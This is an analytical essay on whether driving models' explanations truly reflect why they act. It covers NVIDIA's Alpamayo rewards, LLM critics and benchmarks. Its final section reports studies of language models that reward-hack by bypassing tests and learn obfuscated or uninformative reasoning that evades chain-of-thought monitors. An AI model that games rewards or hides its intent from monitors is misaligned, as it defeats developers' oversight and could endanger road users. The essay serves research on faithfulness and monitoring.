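The judges rated all versions on the same clips, which can make a comparison more precise, but this one is still inconclusive. The weakly tied version was ahead by five clips. Even if those were the only clips on which the two versions differed, five tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way about 6% of the time. Detecting a true difference of 2 points with an 80% chance would take about 9,000 clips per version, assuming independent ratings.

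So the ratings could have shown a large gap, say 15 points, and there was none. The judges accepted 91 to 94% of the descriptions of what the car was doing but only 62 to 66% of the reasons, so the ratings clearly separated those two kinds of sentence. They could not rank the tied and untied explainers. Kim and colleagues suggested that the strong tie did slightly worse because the controller also attends to places where a stop sign could be, which may confuse the explainer. If so, following the controller more closely would make the text less convincing, but a deficit of four clips is too small to need an explanation.

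More clips would fix the sampling error, though not the judges' lack of information about the controller.

### When explanations change the policy

The strongest objection to this argument is that it assumes the driving policy is fixed. If a network learns to drive and to explain at the same time, learning the explanations may change how it drives. It might learn to stop because of the red light, since people keep mentioning the light in their explanations, and then "because the light is red" would be a true account of why it stopped.

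Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed this for driving. They had crowd workers label 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets with four possible actions and 21 standard explanations, such as "traffic light is green". One network predicted both, with the loss

$$L = L_A + \lambda L_E,$$

where $L_A$ is the error on actions, $L_E$ the error on explanations, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Xu and colleagues argued that a network told only to slow down must work out for itself that the light matters, whereas the explanation label supplies the connection. They reported that predicting explanations improved the prediction of actions.

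Both errors adjust the layers that the two outputs share, but $L$ does not require the action output to use what those layers have learned about the light. $L$ is just as low if the explanation output relies on the light and the action output relies on something else that predicts the action equally well.

There is good evidence that networks sometimes connect the explanations they learn to the choices they make. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents by reinforcement learning to enter a room of four objects and pick the odd one out. In one experiment the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so choosing by any of these earned the reward. At test time a different object was unique in each respect, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use. Agents trained without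 explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature. Other agents had also learned to predict a sentence that mentioned only one feature, such as shape, and they chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, even though the reward had never favoured it over the others.

This closely resembles the 90 clips with both a red light and a stopped car. Two cues coincide, people name one, and the policy comes to use that one. If driving models learned like this, an explainer that always named the light would gradually turn policy B into one that stops for lights, and the explainer's rationales would become true. The evidence comes from toy rooms with three training runs per condition, but it refutes the claim that explanation labels can only teach a network to produce explanations.

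Several features of the experiment helped, and driving models share them to different degrees. One was that the explanation and action outputs read the same internal memory, which both training signals shaped. Kim and colleagues' model lacks this feature entirely because its controller was frozen. Alpamayo-R1 has it in part, since its backbone learns rationales and a coded version of the trajectory together. But the path generator that steers on the road is a separate network, and NVIDIA blocks the generator's training signal from reaching the backbone.

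The explanations in the odd-one-out tasks also concerned what the agent itself had just done. Lampinen and colleagues found that sentences about objects in the room that were unrelated to the agent's behaviour helped much less, and sentences about other rooms did not help at all. Driving labels explain the recorded driver's behaviour, which matches the model's own only as far as the model has learned to copy the driver. Lampinen and colleagues also found that explanations helped when the agent had to predict them, but not when it received them as input, probably because an agent can easily ignore an input. A driving rationale is both a target for the text output and an input to the planner.

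Competition from other cues is perhaps the most important condition. Colour was easier to learn than shape, and the explanations overcame that. The ego history is harder to overcome because it predicts a car's path very well by itself over a few seconds. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* with about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of real drives. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote a rationale for each scene, given the true positions of objects and the path the driver went on to take. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 rationales and sent back two, so the rationales were highly plausible. Song and colleagues then fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on different versions of the data. The open-loop score below compares the plan with the recorded path, and the closed-loop score comes from a test in which the plan moves a simulated car.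 Both are out of 100 at a three-second horizon.

| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| rationale, then path | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| path only | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| path only, no camera images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| rationale, then path, but no ego history, current speed or navigation | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Neither learning the rationales nor removing the cameras made a difference that showed up in these scores. The model trained on rationales also kept its scores when Song and colleagues swapped in images of a contradictory scene at test time. It had learned to write about lights and pedestrians, but it planned from the car's own motion. According to the reply, joint training should prevent this outcome.

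Still, a test that a model can pass without seeing the scene is poorly suited to measuring the benefits of seeing it. Rationales do help in the NVIDIA experiments, where the scenes come from moments just before the driver changes behaviour, when the ego history is less informative. On the challenging scenes, *Alpamayo-R1* reports an average error over six seconds (for the best of six predicted paths) of 0.994 metres after training on paths alone. Adding short descriptions of the motion, such as "gentle decelerate", reduces this to 0.928, and replacing them with full rationales reduces it to 0.868. About half of the gain therefore comes from text that gives no reasons. The other half seems to depend on the reasons, or at least on the scene details that they mention. On ordinary scenes, the total gain over path-only training is between 2% and 7%.

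Explanation training can probably make a policy use the causes people name if text and planning share internal features and no easier cue predicts the path. Alpamayo 1.5, a newer version of the NVIDIA model, keeps the same architecture and adds reinforcement learning to align text and action, according to *VLADriveBench* (2026), yet Chembu and colleagues found no measurable influence of its rationale on its path. That result is evidence against the planner reading the text. It is weaker evidence against explanations having taught the policy which causes to use, because a policy could have learned from them to respond to red lights and then no longer need the text. Testing this requires changing the light in the input and checking whether the path changes.

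### What NVIDIA expects imitation to miss

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* gives four reasons why its model needs more than supervised fine-tuning. The first is that the labels are biased and noisy. Language models wrote most of them, some name the wrong cause, and a model can fit these mistakes as easily as correct explanations. This is unavoidable with $L_{\text{text}}$, since $q$ includes the annotators' errors.

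The model may also generalize poorly, memorizing common reasoning patterns and failing in new situations. This is a reasonable worry because much of a human explanation is stock phrasing. The same problem arises in the five clips in which B runs the light, where the labels give no guidance.

NVIDIA also lists weak visual grounding as a problem. Predicting the next word does not force the text to agree with the image, so the model may cite things that are not in the scene. A model that imitated careful annotators perfectly would rarely make this mistake, because they rarely make it. But a model that has not yet learned to find red lights in the image can still lower its loss by learning that stops usually coincide with them.

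The last limit is that the model's reasoning and action can be inconsistent. The model learns both, but no term in the loss penalizes a mismatch between them, so the text may describe a stop while the path continues. Training also partly hides this problem. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each word from the preceding words of the *reference* rationale, and then the path from the whole rationale, but on the road it has to continue from its own text. It gets no feedback during training on what happens when that text is wrong.

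The list omits rationales that avoid all four faults but are still untrue of the model. For example, when policy B stops behind a car at a red light and the explainer outputs "because the light is red", the rationale gives the wrong cause for the stop, even though the label is accurate about a sensible driver, the situation is familiar, the light is in the image, and the stated stop matches the path.

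## Grading rationales with metrics and language models

To correct the faults of imitation, NVIDIA has the model write its own rationales, grades them, and trains the model on the grades. Policy B stops only for the car ahead, so a useful grader would have to mark down its rationale "because the light is red". Current graders receive the rationale and a reference rationale, and sometimes the question or a camera image. When policies A and B both stop behind a car at a red light, these inputs can be identical, which leaves the grader no basis for grading the two policies differently.

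### Counting shared words

BLEU and ROUGE, which come from research on translation and summarization, count the words or word sequences that two texts share, much as CIDEr does. If the reference rationale is "the car stops because the light is red", the sentence "the car stops because the light is green" shares seven of its eight words with the reference but gives an absurd reason. "It is halting for a red signal" means the same thing as the reference, yet only two of its seven words match.

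*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in practice. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, often failed to reflect whether an answer named the right object. A model fine-tuned on DriveLM also got misleadingly high scores from such metrics because it had learned the expected answer format. A better metric would give full marks to "it is halting for a red signal", but it would also give them to policy B's rationale.

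### Judges that agree with people

Marcu and colleagues trained a classifier, Lingo-Judge, to label answers in LingoQA as correct or incorrect. NVIDIA reports a Spearman correlation of 0.95 between Lingo-Judge and human evaluations, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Developers use it to compare models. *Alpamayo-R1* reports scores of 59.6 for GPT-4V and 66.2 for NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason, the backbone of its driving model. By August 2026, Alpamayo 1.5 had reached 74.2 and the larger Alpamayo 2 Super 79.2, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview of the Alpamayo models.

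These gains probably reflect a real improvement in answering questions about road scenes. But a high correlation with human ratings shows only that the judge can replace the human raters, who could not tell policy A from policy B either. Raising the correlation from 0.95 to 1 would make Lingo-Judge a slightly better measure of plausibility but would not improve it as a measure of faithfulness.

Another common grader is a general language model, which compares an answer with a reference. Sima and colleagues made such a GPT score the main metric for DriveLM's questions about perception, prediction and planning. A language model handles paraphrase much better than word counting does, and developers can instruct it to check for qualities such as a sound causal link. But it grades the text whether or not the text has anything to do with the car's path.

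NVIDIA's out-of-distribution reasoning benchmark, which uses unusual driving scenes, illustrates this. NVIDIA lists a score of 0.414 for Alpamayo 1.5, 0.433 for Alpamayo 2 Super and 0.502 for GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. GPT-5.5 comes first even though it has no driving system of its own to explain, so the score can't be measuring how faithfully a model's rationale describes the computation behind its path. It may well be a good measure of reasoning about traffic.

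### Answers about black images

Xie and colleagues built DriveBench to test whether driving explanations depend on the images at all. It contains 20,498 question-answer pairs based on the nuScenes half of DriveLM. About 78.6% of the original multiple-choice answers about the car's own behaviour were "going straight", so they resampled the questions to balance the options. They also removed questions that need more than one frame and preferred questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly.

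Twelve models answered the same questions with clean images, with fifteen kinds of damaged image (including fog, darkness, motion blur and failed cameras), and with completely black images. GPT-3.5 graded the answers out of 100 for correctness, coherence and whether the explanation fitted the answer. The table gives four models' scores on open-ended questions. Planning questions ask what the car should do, and prediction questions ask what other road users will do.

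| Model | Planning: clean | Planning: damaged | Planning: black | Prediction: clean | Prediction: damaged | Prediction: black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.75 | 75.36 | 73.21 | 51.30 | 49.94 | 49.05 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 61.30 | 63.07 | 53.35 | 49.35 | 43.49 | 5.57 |
| DriveLM's model | 68.71 | 67.60 | 65.24 | 44.33 | 39.71 | 4.70 |
| Dolphins | 52.91 | 53.77 | 60.98 | 32.66 | 29.88 | 39.98 |

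Damaging the images changed each model's planning score by at most four points, but it lowered people's scores on the behaviour questions from 69.5 to 54.1. With black images, GPT-4o scored about 96% as high as with clean images, and Dolphins, a model made for driving, scored higher than with clean images.

The row for DriveLM's model is the most relevant because that model was trained on DriveLM's human-written answers. Without a view of the road, it kept 95% of its planning score but lost almost 90% of its prediction score. Advice like "slow down and keep a safe distance" suits most scenes, so a model can learn to give it without images of the road, and the grader will usually accept it.

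Removing the images affected some models much more than others. On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.0% with images and 59.5% without, but Qwen2-VL 72B fell from 60.0% to 23.5% and Phi-3 from 54.5% to 17.5%. Some models clearly relied on the images, and their scores reflected the loss. Xie and colleagues attribute the stable scores to general knowledge and to clues in the questions, which often state the camera and the object's position in the image.

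People got 93.3% of these perception questions right, yet their average GPT score was 47.67. They had only picked an option, while the grading instructions rewarded a detailed explanation. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with the models unfair. Such a score also gives marks for explanatory text on top of a correct choice, which matters if it is used as a training reward.

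Xie and colleagues also repeated questions with wording that mentioned the damage to the image, such as snow. Accuracy then fell for most models, by 13 points for GPT-4o on dark images. Models now sometimes answered that the image was too poor to decide, which is scored as wrong on a multiple-choice question. Without the hint, the same models mostly gave a confident answer. Training a model on such a score would therefore reward guessing over saying that the image is too poor to decide.

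These were models from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-3.5 is a weak grader by current standards. Xie and colleagues found that scores separated the models better when the grader also received the question and information about the driving scene. A current grader with access to the images would probably catch many of the blind answers. It could also check whether a rationale describes the scene accurately, but not whether it explains how the model reached its decision.

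### Three rewards for one output

*Alpamayo-R1* uses grades to train the model. It samples outputs that each contain a rationale and a trajectory, gives each output a three-part reward, and uses the rewards in the GRPO update.

**The critic.** A large reasoning model (the paper names DeepSeek-R1 and Cosmos-Reason as examples) receives the camera view at the last moment of the two-second history, the reference rationale from the Chain of Causation labels, and the driving model's own rationale. It marks how well the two rationales agree:

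| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | behaviour and causes fully consistent with the reference |
| 4 | behaviour correct, causes mostly consistent |
| 3 | behaviour roughly correct, reasoning incomplete or slightly wrong |
| 2 | behaviour partly wrong, or reasoning largely inconsistent |
| 1 | behaviour wrong or contradicting the reference |
| 0 | unrelated or opposite |

The critic does not receive the trajectory. "Behaviour" in this table means the behaviour described in the text, so the correct rationale "stop for the van" can get a 5 even if the planned path runs into the van. The critic also receives only one moment of video. It can check that a van is there, but it has to rely on brake lights or the reference rationale to judge whether the van has been slowing down.

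The consistency check tests whether the rationale matches the planned path. Simple rules convert the path into basic movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and another step extracts the intended manoeuvre from the rationale. The output gets 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the rationale contains no recognizable manoeuvre from the closed list. The cause named in the rationale does not affect the score.

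**The trajectory score.** This part ignores the text and combines three measurements of the planned path:

$$r_{\text{traj}} = w_1 d^2 + w_2 C + w_3 J.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took, $C$ is 1 if the planned path hits something and 0 otherwise, and $J$ measures jerk, or how abruptly acceleration changes. Higher values of all three are worse, so the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ have to be negative for the sum to work as a reward.

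Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so NVIDIA concentrates it on selected scenes. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to its own outputs with those the rewards would imply. It gives priority to the scenes where these differ most and mixes in a similar number of random ones. This is sensible if the model's preference is a mistake. But a scene is also likely to be selected if the model tends to name the true cause of its stop while annotators name another. Training would then concentrate on the truthful rationales that differ most from the references.

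### What the rewards changed

NVIDIA tested the rewards on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The path error below is the average distance in metres between the recorded path and the model's most likely path. A close encounter is a near miss or worse with another road user.

| Training | Path error | Critic's mark | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
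| + critic | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + critic and consistency | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + critic, consistency and safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

If the consistency score is the average of the 0-or-1 reward, the stated manoeuvre matched the path in about 62% of cases after imitation alone. The mismatch that NVIDIA expected from fine-tuning was therefore quite common.

Rewarding only the critic's mark raised that mark by 45%, but the rationales became worse descriptions of what the car was about to do (consistency fell to 0.53), and the path error rose slightly. This is the clearest example of plausibility pressure in the driving literature so far, and the developers reported it themselves. *Alpamayo-R1* states that optimizing reasoning quality alone can produce "fluent but causally disconnected explanations".

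Another possible explanation is that the new rationales were harder to parse with the rules, since unreadable text also scores 0. This seems unlikely, because the rationales had become more similar to the references, which state decisions from the same closed list. A fairly simple explanation for the worse path error is that GRPO makes the whole output more likely, including its trajectory, so when only the text is rewarded, a poor path that follows a good rationale is reinforced too.

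The close-encounter rate, by contrast, fell from 6.9% to 5.8% when only the text earned a reward, so learning to name the right hazards may have made the driving a little safer. But the difference is small, and the table has no error ranges.

Adding the consistency reward raised consistency to 0.85 and cut the path error to 1.92, well below the starting value. The model can improve consistency by changing the text to fit the path or the path to fit the text. The critic's mark stayed at 4.5 while the path moved closer to the human driver's, so much of the change was probably in the path. One of NVIDIA's examples fits this reading. At a stop sign, the fine-tuned model's rationale was to stop and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never resumed. After training with the consistency reward, the path included the acceleration.

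The safety reward cut close encounters to 3.7% but slightly worsened the other results. NVIDIA's headline gains of 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in consistency come from the model trained without this reward. With all three rewards, the gains were about 42% and 34%. The critic that measured reasoning quality also supplied the reasoning reward, so the gain shows that training raised the critic's score but is weaker evidence that the reasoning improved.

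### How a truthful rationale loses

Consider again the junction where the car is second in the queue, behind a braking van at a red light. The reference names the van, because NVIDIA's labelling rules prefer the immediate cause. Suppose the model behaves like policy A and stops only because of the light. It produces two outputs with identical trajectories:

- "Stop because the van ahead is braking." This matches the reference, so the critic gives it 5.
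- "Stop because the light is red." This is true of the model, but the critic gives it 3, for correct behaviour with slightly wrong reasoning.

Both state a stop and both plan one, so both get 1 for consistency. They also get the same trajectory score, $t$. If the three parts are simply added, the calculation is

$$r_1 = 6 + t, \qquad r_2 = 4 + t, \qquad \bar r = 5 + t, \qquad A_1 = +1, \qquad A_2 = -1.$$

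The consistency and trajectory rewards cancel, so only the critic's score determines which output gets more weight. With $\beta = 1$, the weights $\exp(\beta A_i)$ give the output that names the van 88% of the total and the truthful one 12%. If the model initially wrote each sentence half the time and training matched these weights exactly, the truthful sentence's share would fall from 50% to 12%. Another round with many samples from the updated model would lower it to about 2%.

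The KL penalty slows this down by keeping the model close to its version at the start of this stage. But that version learned its rationales from the same kind of labels, so it is not a neutral reference. A more lenient critic might give the truthful sentence a 4, which would halve the advantages without changing their signs.

This update doesn't train the model to react to the van, since both outputs contain the same path, so at first it only replaces a true rationale with a false one. Rewarding the word "van" could still strengthen the network's internal representation of vans, and the planner might then start to use it, as happened with shapes in the odd-one-out experiments.

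For a policy that stops because of the van, the same numbers make the rationale more truthful. The critic favours the cause the annotator gave, rather than being biased against truth as such. Whether that cause is also the reason the model acted depends on what the model learned about driving.

### What the critic is good for

Developers still have decent reasons to use such a critic. A model trained by imitation sometimes mentions things that are not there. If its rationale is "yield to the pedestrian" at an empty crossing, neither the reference nor the image will include a pedestrian, so the critic should give a low mark. Such a rationale can't be right about what caused the car's action, unless the model mistook something for a pedestrian. Removing rationales like this probably makes the text more faithful on average.

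The critic also gives feedback on text the model itself wrote, which supervised fine-tuning never does. *Alpamayo-R1* adds that judging a rationale is easier than producing one, so a language model that would drive badly may still judge driving explanations reliably.

NVIDIA's examples show the improvement it hopes for. In one, as the car approached a construction site, the fine-tuned model's rationale covered ordinary traffic and a red car ahead. After training with the critic, the rationale included the construction barriers and a small move to the right to avoid them. An engineer would surely prefer the second rationale, because the first omitted the most important thing in the scene. If the path also moves right, the barriers are a much better guess at the cause than the red car.

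The critic's reliability is less clear. GPT-5 agreed with human evaluators 92% of the time, but that was on true-or-false checks of the dataset labels. NVIDIA chose that format because language models can hallucinate when they grade free text directly. The critic in reinforcement learning does grade free text directly, with a single mark from 0 to 5. It may agree with people just as often, but the 92% figure does not establish this. Even a critic that agreed perfectly with people would still give the truthful rationale at the junction a 3.

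### Fitting the story to the act

The consistency reward addresses mismatches between the rationale and the car's behavior, which matter to everyone who reads a rationale. Any passenger would see that something is wrong if the screen showed "stopping" while the car accelerated. The check takes little compute and is hard to dispute. It compares the text with the car's actual plan, which the critic never does, and the ablation suggests that it improves the driving.

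But it compares only the manoeuvre, so any explanation that says to stop gets full marks when the planned path stops, whether the reason given is a red light, a braking van or something irrelevant like the day of the week. The critic would reject the irrelevant reason because it doesn't match the reference. Together, the two rewards favour explanations whose manoeuvre matches the path and whose reason matches the annotator's. A model can satisfy both by working out what it is about to do and then supplying the usual reason for it.

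A model can write its rationale before its trajectory and still not use the rationale to plan. It already has the ego history when it writes the rationale. If falling speed will make the planner stop, the text generator can use the same cue to predict the stop, write "stop", and add the van as the reason. The consistency score would be perfect even if the planner never used the text. A high score could therefore mean that the text controls the path, that a shared cue drives both, or some mixture of the two.

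A model could also raise its score by stating manoeuvres that are easy to match. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) collected 150 pairs of rationales and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 and found no pairs for three of the eight steering decisions on NVIDIA's list. The model rarely or never wrote that it was briefly crossing a lane line to avoid an obstacle, pulling over, or aborting a manoeuvre. These manoeuvres are rare in ordinary driving, so the reward may not have caused the gap, but it does nothing to encourage them.

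*Drive the Thoughts* also has its raters judge a rationale's reliability without using the trajectory, so that this judgement doesn't depend on whether text and path agree. This separation is useful because a rationale can describe the scene correctly but disagree with the path, or match the path but misdescribe the scene. Even when a rationale passes both checks, though, the engineer still can't tell whether the car stopped for the red light or for the van.

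### NVIDIA's releases in 2026

NVIDIA released the first open Alpamayo model, with 10 billion parameters, in January 2026. NVIDIA's overview of the model family lists reinforcement learning as a feature of the next version, Alpamayo 1.5, but not of the first. *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (NVIDIA, 2026) announced version 1.5 in March and credited reinforcement learning with improving reasoning quality, trajectory accuracy and the alignment between them. The original paper had the same three targets, but the announcement doesn't give the reward formulas or their weights. NVIDIA also published training scripts that let developers define their own rewards for all three targets.

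NVIDIA's model card for Alpamayo 1.5 repeats the old gains of 45% and 37%, followed by a leftover internal reminder to update the number once there is a 10-billion-parameter model. Those gains come from the ablation on a model one-twentieth that size. Larger models may respond better or worse to the critic, so the figures are weak evidence about the rationales that version 1.5 produces.

The 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super followed in the summer. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes it as also trained with reinforcement learning, again without the rewards for rationales. The model can also write reasoning labels for new driving clips, and NVIDIA suggests using Alpamayo models to evaluate smaller ones that will run in cars. The Alpamayo models' rationales may then become the references or grading standards for the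 next generation. If reinforcement learning has made a model's text more like the annotators' and less like an account of its own decisions, a smaller model that learns from it will learn to write the same kind of text, one step further removed from any driver.

AlpaGym, a training system that NVIDIA released alongside Alpamayo 2 Super, currently supports Alpamayo 1.5. The model drives in a simulator, where its own braking and steering determine what it encounters next. In NVIDIA's example, the reward is a weighted sum of progress along the route (weight 1), collisions (−10), leaving the road (−5) and distance from the recorded path (−0.01). This reward doesn't score the rationale, either for naming the van or for matching the manoeuvre, so it can influence the text only through how well the car drives.

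## What reinforcement learning did to language models' reasoning, and how far the comparison holds

A reward that scores only the driving can still change a model's rationales, and so can a critic that reads them. Researchers have studied both effects in language models, many of which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) explains why this text is often informative. Reinforcement learning searches for chains of thought that lead to high-reward answers. The model learned language from human writing, so the chains that help it most are likely to be in ordinary words. If it writes that a programming task looks hard and that it will try to skip some tests, it becomes more likely to skip them than to actually fix the code, and a reader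 can predict this from the text.

The driving model learned its rationales by imitation, whether or not they helped it plan a path. They may therefore never have been informative, whereas a language model's reasoning was informative because it was useful, and can stop being informative.

### Pressure on the reasoning itself

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used programming tasks in which a model has to make a set of tests pass. Models sometimes learn reward hacking on such tasks, earning the reward in a way the developers did not intend, for example by bypassing the tests instead of fixing the program. The researchers had GPT-4o look for hacks while one of OpenAI's most advanced models was in training. GPT-4o caught 95% of the instances of two widespread hacks when it could read the model's chain of thought, and 60% when it could see only the model's actions and outputs. The reasoning was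 therefore quite monitorable, meaning that a reader could usually tell from it what the model was doing.

They then trained a less advanced model and rewarded it for passing the tests without triggering a monitor of its reasoning. This model produced more genuine solutions and hacked less than one trained on the tests alone. But it still hacked at a significant rate, and the monitor now detected almost none of the hacks.

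The result depended on how long training lasted. Early on, training against the monitor improved the model. Baker and colleagues also let each model retry up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution, so that they could compare the two on equal terms. About a quarter of the way into training, the share of hacks among accepted solutions began to rise quickly for the model trained against the monitor, while it stayed low for the other. They could see this only because they had built the tasks so that a program could detect the hacks, and a developer without such a check would have seen better test results and fewer alarms.

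The monitor read only the reasoning. Baker and colleagues point out that a monitor that also saw the model's actions would have caught hacks this simple. NVIDIA's critic has a similar limitation, since it grades the rationale without the trajectory.

In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI recommends denying automated graders access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, adds that the company evaluates monitorability during training. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't address supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, the source of most driving rationales.

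Even developers with a policy against grading the chain of thought have done so by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had had access to the chain of thought in part of the training of several released models. According to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), by the safety organisation Redwood Research, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete training attempts) for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but it expects one under enough pressure from grading and has kept its policy. NVIDIA, by contrast, grades rationales on purpose, because improving them is one of its aims.

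### Pressure on the answer alone

Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough to protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) explains that the same model produces both the reasoning and the graded output. Baker and colleagues had earlier raised the possibility that, for the same reason, developers' training of outputs to follow usage policies could also affect the chain of thought. Redwood Research states that researchers have since observed this effect, and considers it plausible that the effect matters more than the small amount of accidental grading.

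For a driving model, it helps to separate two routes by which a reward on the path can reach the text. Training changes the probability of a rationale $c$ according to the advantage $A$ of the whole output, so the average push on the text is

$$g_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}\big[A \,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid x)\big].$$

Suppose the reward scores only the path, and the planner ignores the rationale. Then $A$ is independent of $c$ for a given scene, and the expression splits into

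$$g_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible rationales add up to one, so the model can't make every rationale more likely at once. On average, therefore, the reward does not push the model toward any particular rationale. The rationale can still change, because updates that improve the path also alter weights that the rationale depends on, but these changes don't tend to make it truer or more plausible.

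If the planner uses the rationale, $A$ depends on $c$, and training favours rationales that lead to good paths. The same process makes a language model's reasoning useful. The AlpaGym reward, which scores only the driving, could therefore make rationales more informative, but only in a model that already plans at least partly from its text.

There is some evidence that training on outputs can help language models in this way. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* examines reports that monitorability rises early in reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. It finds that the gain does not always occur and depends strongly on the training data, including their diversity.

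### When the reward and the request disagree

Yan and Hewitt tested a common kind of output pressure, a reward that favours something other than what the prompt asks for. No grader scored the reasoning. From the same base model, they trained one copy with a true reward and another with a misspecified reward, and gave both the same prompts. They repeated this for three base models, with three runs each, on three tasks:

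- Length: the prompt asked for at most a certain number of words. The true reward paid for staying within the limit, and the misspecified one for exceeding it.
- Judging: the model divided a preference score between two answers, labelled as coming from Gemini and Claude, that people liked equally. The true reward favoured an even split, and the misspecified one favoured giving 90% to Gemini.
- Coding: the prompt asked for a program that passed all the tests. The misspecified reward paid only for programs that passed some of the tests and failed others.

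A separate language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the task and the chain of thought, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated goal.

Yan and Hewitt scored the monitor in two ways. The reward-intent score multiplies the share of outputs it flags from the misaligned copy by the share it leaves unflagged from the correctly trained one. The intervention score looks at the hacks themselves and corrects for those that would have happened anyway. In coding, for instance, one model's hack rate was 0.67 with the misspecified reward and 0.15 with the true one, so the reward accounts for

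$$R = \frac{0.67 - 0.15}{0.67} \approx 0.78$$

of the hacks. A monitor that flags 78% of them gets full credit for detection, and one that flags 39% gets half. False alarms then lower the score. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the range over the three models.

| Task | Hack rate, true reward | Hack rate, misspecified reward | Intervention score | Reward-intent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
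| Length | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08–0.31 | 0.30–0.34 |
| Judging | 0.00 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.01–0.04 |
| Coding | 0.11–0.15 | 0.59–0.67 | 0.00–0.27 | 0.01–0.26 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacking outputs. Yan and Hewitt found that the reasoning sometimes still discussed the stated goal, such as staying within the word limit, before an output up to three times as long as allowed. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to short phrases such as "Output code", which gave the monitor nothing to evaluate. In other coding runs, it contained a draft of the program, and the monitor could detect the fault. The coding scores therefore vary between runs by about as much as the scores themselves. A stronger monitor did somewhat better on length and coding but not on judging, where the reasoning rarely mentioned the preference for Gemini.

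"Degrades" is a slightly odd word for the title to use about misspecification's effect on monitorability, because Yan and Hewitt chose tasks where hacking would be rare before training, so the models had never hacked openly at an earlier stage. For length and judging, monitorability mostly stayed low while hacking rose, so the models learned to hack without learning to mention it. The coding runs in which the reasoning collapsed look more like a real loss of monitorability.

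They also removed the word limit from the prompt, in case the open contradiction had caused the problem. The intervention score fell from 0.31 to 0.15 for one model and from 0.08 to 0.05 for another, but rose from 0.23 to 0.37 for the third. That model listed many topics to cover, so the monitor could infer that a long answer would follow. This version is closer to driving, where the input usually doesn't state what the reward favours. The results suggest that a reader can predict an output from a text that contains part of the plan, even if the text doesn't mention the reward.

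In another test, Yan and Hewitt gave the misaligned models' reasoning to base models that had never learned the hacks and had them write the answers. On the length task, about 85 to 92% of those answers broke the limit, although the monitor had found little wrong with the same reasoning. Reasoning can therefore influence an answer without helping a reader predict it. Similarly, showing that a driving model's rationale influences the car's path would not show that an engineer can learn anything from the rationale.

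A driving model's reward could plausibly be misspecified too. NVIDIA's example reward for AlpaGym penalizes collisions and leaving the road but has no term for red lights. The progress gained by crossing an empty junction on red might outweigh the small penalty for departing from the recorded path. A model could then learn to cross on red while its rationales still described good driving, as annotators' do, without anyone having trained it to hide anything.

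As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt had a language model compare outputs with their scores and guess what the reward favours. They put this description into half of the prompts during a new training run, then trained the model to write the same kind of reasoning without seeing the description. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, the average intervention score rose by 0.24, and the average reward-intent score rose by 0.42. The method also caused false alarms about correctly trained models, especially in judging. The result is encouraging for finding faults in a reward, but a general statement of what the reward favours may still give the wrong reason for a particular output.

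### Aligned, orthogonal or in conflict

In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) ask when developers can safely optimize reasoning. The title lists three ways a reward on the reasoning can relate to the reward on the output. Yan and Hewitt cite the paper as evidence that reasoning can become obfuscated when the two rewards conflict.

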